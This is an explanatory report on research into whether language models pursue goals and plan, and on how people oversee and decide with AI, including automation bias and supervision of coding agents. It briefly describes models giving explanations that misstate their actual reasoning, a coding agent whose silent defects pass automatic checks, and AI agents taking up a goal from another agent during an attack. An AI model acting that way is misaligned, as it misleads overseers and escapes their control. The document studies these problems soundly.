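To avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of goals, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with the best result that its skills allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its skills − random result)

A model that makes full use of its skills scores 1, even if the result is poor. Suppose a model has to build a tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give a height of 15 cm, and the model can measure well enough to reach 18 cm. If it actually builds 17 cm, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm that its measuring skill could have added.

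In the experiments, models received three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, but the models could measure as often as they liked. In a separate test, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate the towers it could have built. In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the simulation disrupted a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes showed it irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

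Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their skills. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor tower without doing so. When the researchers told another model to "really go for it", its results improved but still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

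The measure separated effort from skill. No model was perfect at the building task with disruptions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o could build almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, yet it did no better than the others on the whole task. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not just the tasks.

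A model may score low because its developers trained it to answer briefly or finish quickly, an aim that competes with careful measurement. It may still have goals, like a loan officer who skims bank statements because her manager wants every file closed by five o'clock. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt.

Their results, from March and April 2025, are also a poor guide to current systems. The experiments excluded models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the simulation's replies. Many newer agents use such models. According to Levine, by May 2026 AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. Such agents can clearly keep working on a task for much longer, but a success rate depends on both skill and effort, so it does not show whether they use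 their full abilities.

### A language model in a maze

A model may also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They asked the model to move to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. The grid was given as text, with one symbol for each cell, and the model could see all of it throughout.

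The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on a side, with one of six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze with no circular paths. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run once the model had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. They used a standard search algorithm to find the best moves.

On average, 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open floors, but only 67% were in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues then mirrored the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. These changes made no significant difference to the model's performance. A model that had only learned to drift towards one corner would have done much worse on some of the altered grids.

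Other grids contained a key:

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model therefore fetched the key reliably when it needed it, but it also tended to move towards the key when the key had no use. In the grid without a door, 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because it was trained on so much text about games. An AI agent at the lender might similarly ask for a payslip that the policy does not require, because loan files usually contain one. In both cases the AI would appear to be pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned and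 that served no purpose.

The researchers examined the model using probes, small programs that learn to read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. One probe predicted what was in each cell of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time or slightly more, while a simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations was right 39% of the time. The better probe located the model's own position and the goal to within two steps on average, even on the largest grids, but it recovered much less information about the walls. The model seems to have had a rough map of the grid, with the most detail about its own position and the goal.

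Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves were reasonable on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This supports their view that many errors came from an imprecise internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the figure needs to be compared with chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the probe had not recovered everything that guided them.

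Another probe tried to read the next ten moves all at once. The model writes out its reasoning before it moves, and the researchers compared its activations before and after this text:

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | about 75% | about 60% | – |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to decode from its activations, but the map was harder to decode. For plans of five or more moves, the probe was more accurate on activations from before the reasoning, though it still got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that had learned to repeat a move would also beat random guessing. The evidence that the model plans several moves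 ahead is therefore weaker than this comparison suggests.

Finally, the researchers tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else, a technique called activation patching. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only in the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes could read the map from the activations, but the experiment did not show that the model used it in that form.

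### Planning a line of verse

Poems provide more direct evidence of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model's features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only near the end, when a rhyme was due.

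When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model prepared for the word "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. The line usually made sense. For example, after a first line about silver moonlight, the model wrote about a meadow so that the new line could end on "green".

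Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model did not always plan, or their method missed some plans. The method replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation, and they say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For "rabbit" and "green", they checked the approximation by changing the real model and watching its output, so those results are stronger evidence than a diagram of features alone.

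Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose two conditions for this kind of planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to write earlier words that lead up to it. Predicting the later word from the activations is not enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily learn to predict the next few numbers, but the model would not need to plan them.

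The researchers tested the conditions on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and switching off its features for "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an". When smaller models failed, strengthening the same kind of feature often corrected them. But even the larger Qwen-3 models rarely worked backwards from the rhyme when writing rhyming couplets.

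Two models can also contain the same information about a rhyme and use it differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The probes worked well on the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the lines to the other rhyme. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models kept drawing on the last word of the first line.

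This means that a decoded plan may be a by-product with no effect on behaviour, so researchers have to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes. Qwen and Llama may still have been able to rhyme and to take some account of what was coming. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026), which used a different kind of intervention, also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters relied on the last word of the first line.

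### Asking the model

A model's explanation of why it did something can be wrong, though asking for one is much easier than studying the network. Anscombe's test for intentional action relies on such explanations, since her man at the pump can say what he is doing and why. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had not added the numbers that way, but had learned from human text to explain addition as people do.

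*What's the plan?* cites a related finding by Turpin and colleagues, who nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote out reasoning that justified those answers without mentioning the nudge. The answer must have influenced the reasoning from the start. If the lender's AI agent writes that it refused an applicant because of her irregular income, she can check and dispute that reason, but it may not be why the agent refused her. To find out, the lender could change only her income in the file and see whether the answer changes.

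### Testing preferences without a candidate goal

Someone who has no particular goal in mind can still test whether a system's choices fit together. Levine describes a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a certain probability. It sets four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
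- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities do not cause sudden reversals.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Suppose the lender shows its AI agent three applicants, two at a time, and the agent prefers Ada to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Ada. No single ranking can explain these choices. Preferences that changed with the order of the files would also be evidence against a stable ranking.

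Passing the test would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that ranks applicants by credit score also never contradicts itself, even though that rule explains everything it does. The test also has to use the system's actual behaviour, not just knowledge of how developers trained it. Reinforcement learning rewards certain outputs, but Levine notes that a trained system often does not pursue that reward in new circumstances.

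### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfect records of a system's choices may fit more than one goal. Suppose an AI agent refuses a loan applicant with a 7% risk of default. By the lender's earlier arithmetic, it would refuse her if it judged the risk correctly and put the cost of a default at 19,000, or if it put the cost at 9,000 but wrongly believed that her risk was 12%. The agent's goal is different in each case. Levine points out that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour without further assumptions.

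Knowing an AI's goal and everything it has done so far is not always enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI whose known goal is for patients to recover. It chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for the patients it has seen. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that fit all the earlier data equally well, but one favours the first treatment for the new patients and the other favours the second. On a scale from −1 to +1, the AI's preference for the second treatment could lie anywhere between −0.4 and +0.8, so observers cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

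If observers know only that something has changed, and not how, they cannot rule out any choice. Seeing the AI act in several environments lets them rule some out. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an observer can recover an agent's predictions from its choices, because in that theorem the observer can test the agent on a large set of goals.

The limits matter to a lender that wants to know whether its software is fair. One definition of fairness compares the outcome the software predicts for an applicant with the outcome it would predict if she had belonged to a different ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the lender cannot determine this difference from the software's behaviour. If outcomes have values between 0 and 1, the differences consistent with that behaviour always cover a range of width 1 that includes zero. The lender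 can still check whether it refuses one group more often than another, but it cannot learn from those figures what the software's internal model implies about the same applicant in another group.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, or it may have learned to look only for something yellow. Each description fits the behaviour, so researchers have to choose one before they can calculate a score. Measurement is even harder with several agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for one depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it.

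They doubt that looking inside a network helps, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But this is weak evidence about the probes in the maze study, because those probes read the activations of a single model during a task, and the same concept is more likely to look similar each time within one model.

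Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score always depends on which goals the researchers considered, but some descriptions of an agent's goals are still better than others. If the lender's AI agent might be after either a payslip or any proof of income, the lender can give it the file of a pensioner who has no payslip and see whether it accepts a pension statement. There will always be some descriptions that no available test can tell apart, but the lender has less reason to care which of those is correct, at least until circumstances change. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations, and they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

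### Which conditions for agency the experiments can test

Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for agency. The maze study is good evidence that GPT-OSS-20B had it in that setting, since the model reached the goal from many positions and took a detour when it needed a key. The poems bear on List's requirement of causal control. Without the "rabbit" features, the line would have ended differently, and lines in quite different poems usually ended with the inserted words. These features work a little like an intention, because they determine how the line will end and shape the words leading up to it. But they do this for only one line of verse, and the definition of intention as "choice with commitment" requires more, such as keeping a plan over several days and noticing when it has failed.

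The experiments provide much less evidence that AI systems have goals of their own. In the block and maze tests, researchers put the goal in the prompt. The useless key shows that training can add an attraction nobody asked for, but a distraction is not yet a goal the system formed for itself. A goal that no person supplied is not necessarily an agent's own either. Levine notes that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that came from another AI agent.

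The experiments do not reach the conditions set by enactivists, Keshet, or Timaite and Castelle, which concern life, meaning and accountability.

A decider, as defined earlier, must treat some outcomes as better than others, and experiments could test this more directly than they have. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that it compared the two by how good the resulting line would be. In the lender's case, researchers could look inside the network for a representation of what a default costs and raise it from 9,000 to 19,000 without changing the estimated risk. If the agent then refused the applicant with a 7% risk and still accepted the one with a 3% risk, that would be strong evidence that it weighs outcomes when it decides.

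## Experiments on people who decide with AI

If a lender buys software that recommends whether to approve a loan, a loan officer still makes the decision. Many people find this reassuring because they expect an officer and a program together to catch more mistakes than either would alone. Researchers can test this expectation by comparing how well people do a task alone, how well the AI does it alone, and how well people do it with the AI's advice.

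### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had made all three measurements. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 effects, each comparing a combination of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g:

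g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better party) / standard deviation of the scores

with a correction for small samples. The pooled result was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On average, it would have been better to leave the task to the better party.

The same combinations did much better than people alone, with g = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 74% of people without it. A lender that only compared its officers with and without the software would think the software was a success, and might never find out that the software did better without the officers.

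*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. Access to the model made little difference, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

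In other cases people and AI do well together. Cabrera and colleagues used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues compare two of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

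The participants were better than the AI at classifying birds, and they did better still with its help. They were poor at detecting fake reviews, and when they made the final decision, the results were less accurate than the AI's alone. In the wider data too, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to be better or worse than the AI, and a very accurate AI also leaves people fewer errors to correct.

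The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people had to pick from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as a loan officer does when she grants or refuses a loan. When people made something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19). That average rests on only 34 effects and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with the lender's recommending software.

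People may still have something to add despite these losses. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that combinations often beat both parties when researchers collect the human and AI judgements independently and merge them with a formula. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* explores this approach for tasks where language models outperform people, weighting each judgement by confidence. At least some of the loss therefore seems to arise when people see the AI's advice and have to decide what to do with it.

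### Results with newer systems

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the losses might have been disappearing as the technology changed.

Newer evidence does not support that hope. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in their earlier analysis:

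| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second row for 2026 uses only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20, and the intervals for the two years overlap, so collaboration has not necessarily got worse. AI agents carried out the search, read the papers and extracted the numbers. When a model from another company rechecked 30 papers, it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

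The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes months to appear, so many of the systems in it are well behind current ones. In the earlier data, human involvement reduced accuracy most on tasks where AI outperformed people, and there will be more of these tasks as AI improves. A review of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, likewise found that AI usually helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

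### Feedback and explanations

A loan officer can learn when to trust the software only if she finds out which of its recommendations were right. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants in a typical study made about 30 judgements in one session, without practice and without being told the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

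In studies that gave participants feedback, the average result against the better party was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in studies that did not, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. The average in those studies was 0.30 with feedback (interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (interval −0.48 to −0.11). An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can learn from experience which explanations to distrust.

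Berger and colleagues conclude that the experiments underestimate what people and AI can do together. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the average for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effects. Studies with feedback may also have used easier tasks, although the direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers controlled for other study features one at a time.

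A lender would find it hard to provide such feedback. A borrower may default three years after a loan officer approves the loan, and if she refuses him, nobody will know whether he would have repaid. She can learn that she trusted the software too much when it recommended granting a loan, but she can hardly ever learn this about its recommendations to refuse one.

Adding an explanation alone to AI advice improves people's decisions little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. People given advice and an explanation did much better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people given advice alone (g = 0.09). The smaller gain would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In the studies with the lowest risk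 of bias, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. A rejected applicant may still be entitled to an explanation, but the lender shouldn't expect explanations to make its officers much better at spotting the software's mistakes.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. The officer makes an error of omission if she does not look closely at a forged payslip because the software failed to flag it, and an error of commission if she follows the software's wrong recommendation to refuse.

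*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether physicians follow incorrect AI advice (errors of commission), conducted with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

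Physicians offered error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those offered suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, although this was optional.

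The trial shows that training and free choice did not protect the physicians from bad advice. But no group worked without AI, so we cannot tell whether the physicians did worse with flawed suggestions than they would have done with none.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found an even larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Ten correct suggestions are a good reason to trust the eleventh, so part of the effect may be sensible trust that the researchers exploited.

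Other studies differ on how common the bias is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, and many of the stronger results came from online workers who had little reason to be careful. However, bad advice strongly affected the physicians and radiologists, who were experts doing familiar work.

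*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were much less likely to withhold judgement. Paying them for accuracy made them override the AI more often and give more correct answers, but they still withheld judgement less often than people without advice. A loan officer might withhold judgement by asking for another document or passing the file to a colleague. If an AI recommendation makes her less likely to do that, she may settle doubtful cases too early, even when she does not simply follow the recommendation.

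The software's owner and the person it advises may also want different things. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

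### Anchoring

Advice can also shift a person's estimate without replacing it. Psychologists call this anchoring when a piece of information, usually the first that someone receives, has more influence than it should. One measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 8%, the software displays 14%, and she settles on 11%. She has moved 3 of the 6 percentage points toward the software's figure, so the weight is one half. She has not accepted that figure, and she may feel that she made up her own mind. But if her limit is 10%, she now refuses someone she would otherwise have accepted.

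Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested anchoring with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate shown. In each round they judged half of the images under time pressure. The researchers calculated how strongly an expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate each predicted the final one.

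The AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own, and its influence grew under time pressure. The experts became more accurate overall, but Rosbach and colleagues found that in 7% of cases, an expert who had been right at first followed the AI to a wrong answer. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that it would generally be rational to give independent, well-meant advice a weight of about one half, though people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experts might have abandoned some correct answers even without advice, as sometimes happens when experts judge the same image twice.

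In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins makes a similar objection to an experiment in which online workers made predictions about students. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, but it was right on only 66.5% of the test cases. Workers who relied on it were using the information they had. To demonstrate bias, a study has to show that people give advice more weight than its apparent accuracy justifies. The stronger evidence of bias in the pathologists is therefore that they relied on the AI more when they were short of time, because time pressure did not make the AI more accurate.

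### Supervising an agent

An AI agent may take many steps before anyone looks at the result, whereas a recommendation gives a loan officer one answer to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and that some of its actions are hard or impossible to undo by the time of the review.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent, which edited their files directly. Its code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had a defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question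 the agent.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Most failures did not come from a refusal to check:

| Step in the check | Tasks, out of 71 |
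|---|---|
| Did something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. In five tasks, they had the evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant. They were also usually confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in place.

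Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of silent defects that participants fixed also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. This fits Berger and colleagues' view of feedback, but by then the participants had also had more practice.

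A visible error seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If larger experiments confirm this pattern, people will pay the least attention to the agents that succeed most often.

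*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites a study by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration with people improved agents' performance. When the users were simulated, however, communication problems added steps.

### The reviewer's arithmetic

Whether a reviewer improves an AI's answers depends on how many wrong answers she corrects and how many right ones she spoils. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that she corrects, and h the share of correct answers that she overturns. The error rate after review is

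e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

This is lower than e only if

h < e × c / (1 − e)

Suppose the lender's software decides 10,000 applications and the reviewer corrects half of its errors:

| AI's error rate | Wrong answers | Corrected | Right answers | Review helps if she overturns fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 9,000 | 5.6% of right answers |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 9,900 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 9,990 | 0.05% |

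If the AI gets 10% of answers wrong, a reviewer can wrongly change one right answer in 18 before her review does more harm than good. If the AI's error rate is 1%, that limit falls to about one in 200.

In the fake hotel review task, the AI was wrong in 27% of cases, and people with its advice were wrong in 31%. If they corrected half of the AI's errors, they must have overturned about 24% of its right answers, which exceeds the limit of 18.5%. In the bird task, where the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overturned a right answer.

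The calculation assumes that every answer is right or wrong, that a correction always produces the right answer, that all errors are equally harmful, and that review takes no time or effort. It also assumes that c stays at one half as the AI improves. This is doubtful, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and the reviewer may pay less attention after a long run of correct answers. The participants who supervised the coding agent fixed only 39% of its silent defects. If a reviewer caught just 10% of the errors of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, she could overturn only about one right answer in 1,000 before her review made the results worse.

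Human review can be worthwhile when one kind of error costs more than another. In the lender's original arithmetic, a default costs 9,000 and a repaid loan earns 1,000. Suppose the software grants 1,000 loans, ten of which would end in default. A reviewer who stops five of those ten saves 45,000. She could then wrongly refuse up to 45 of the 990 good borrowers, or about 4.5%, before the lost earnings cancelled the saving. If every error counted equally, the limit would be five. The calculation leaves out the losses of the borrowers she wrongly refuses.

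### Responsibility, rare errors and long practice

Participants in these experiments seldom have to answer for a bad decision. The physicians in Pakistan diagnosed fictitious patients, and a participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem worth more effort. A loan officer whose manager asks about every default might check the software's recommendations more carefully. She might also follow them more closely, because a mistake the software recommended is easier to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but an hour-long task cannot reproduce years of answering to the same manager and customers.

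Rare disasters are also hard to study in short experiments. If 100 participants each judged 30 different cases, the experiment would have only about a one-in-four chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Researchers therefore plant errors, but people may behave differently when almost a third of the suggestions are wrong than when nearly all are right. Averages also count a catastrophic error the same as a trivial one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people involved in a task that AI does better on average may be worthwhile if they prevent some of the rare, most harmful errors.

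An officer who works with the same software for years may learn where it fails, which participants cannot do in 30 trials. But she may also lose the skill she needs to check it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a regular AI user who felt that her programming was "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI.

Experiments like these also require correct answers to compare predictions against. Researchers can find out which species a bird belongs to or whether a borrower repaid, so they can measure whether people or AI predict better. They have no correct answer for how bad a default is, so these experiments cannot show whether people or AI are better at valuing outcomes.

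According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled research on oversight has mostly used artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI at work. Records of people approving or stopping agents' actions at work cover months instead of minutes, but nobody has planted a known number of errors among those actions.

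## What deployed AI agents show about who decides

People who use AI agents at work leave records of what they approved, refused and stopped. Anthropic has published several analyses of these records from Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission before each of these actions by default, though users could turn the requests off.

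### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking any permission in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

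Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This makes sense, because someone who approves every command can stop the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt. But as The Decoder pointed out, experienced users don't intervene much more often, and about 91% of their turns run without an interruption. The figures are also averages, so they don't show that the people who switch off permission requests are the ones who interrupt. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

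In late September, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January, one in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and changes to the product mattered as well as the models' abilities. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled.

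Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. The user then chooses from a list that the agent drew up. If an agent at the lender asks the loan officer whether to refuse an applicant or request another year of bank statements, she may not think of offering a smaller loan.

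Anthropic could examine only single actions by agents that other companies have built on its models. It had Claude classify 998,481 of them, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. A lender's refusal letter would belong to that group. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a result before they use it.

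### Who plans and who carries out

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The paper distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

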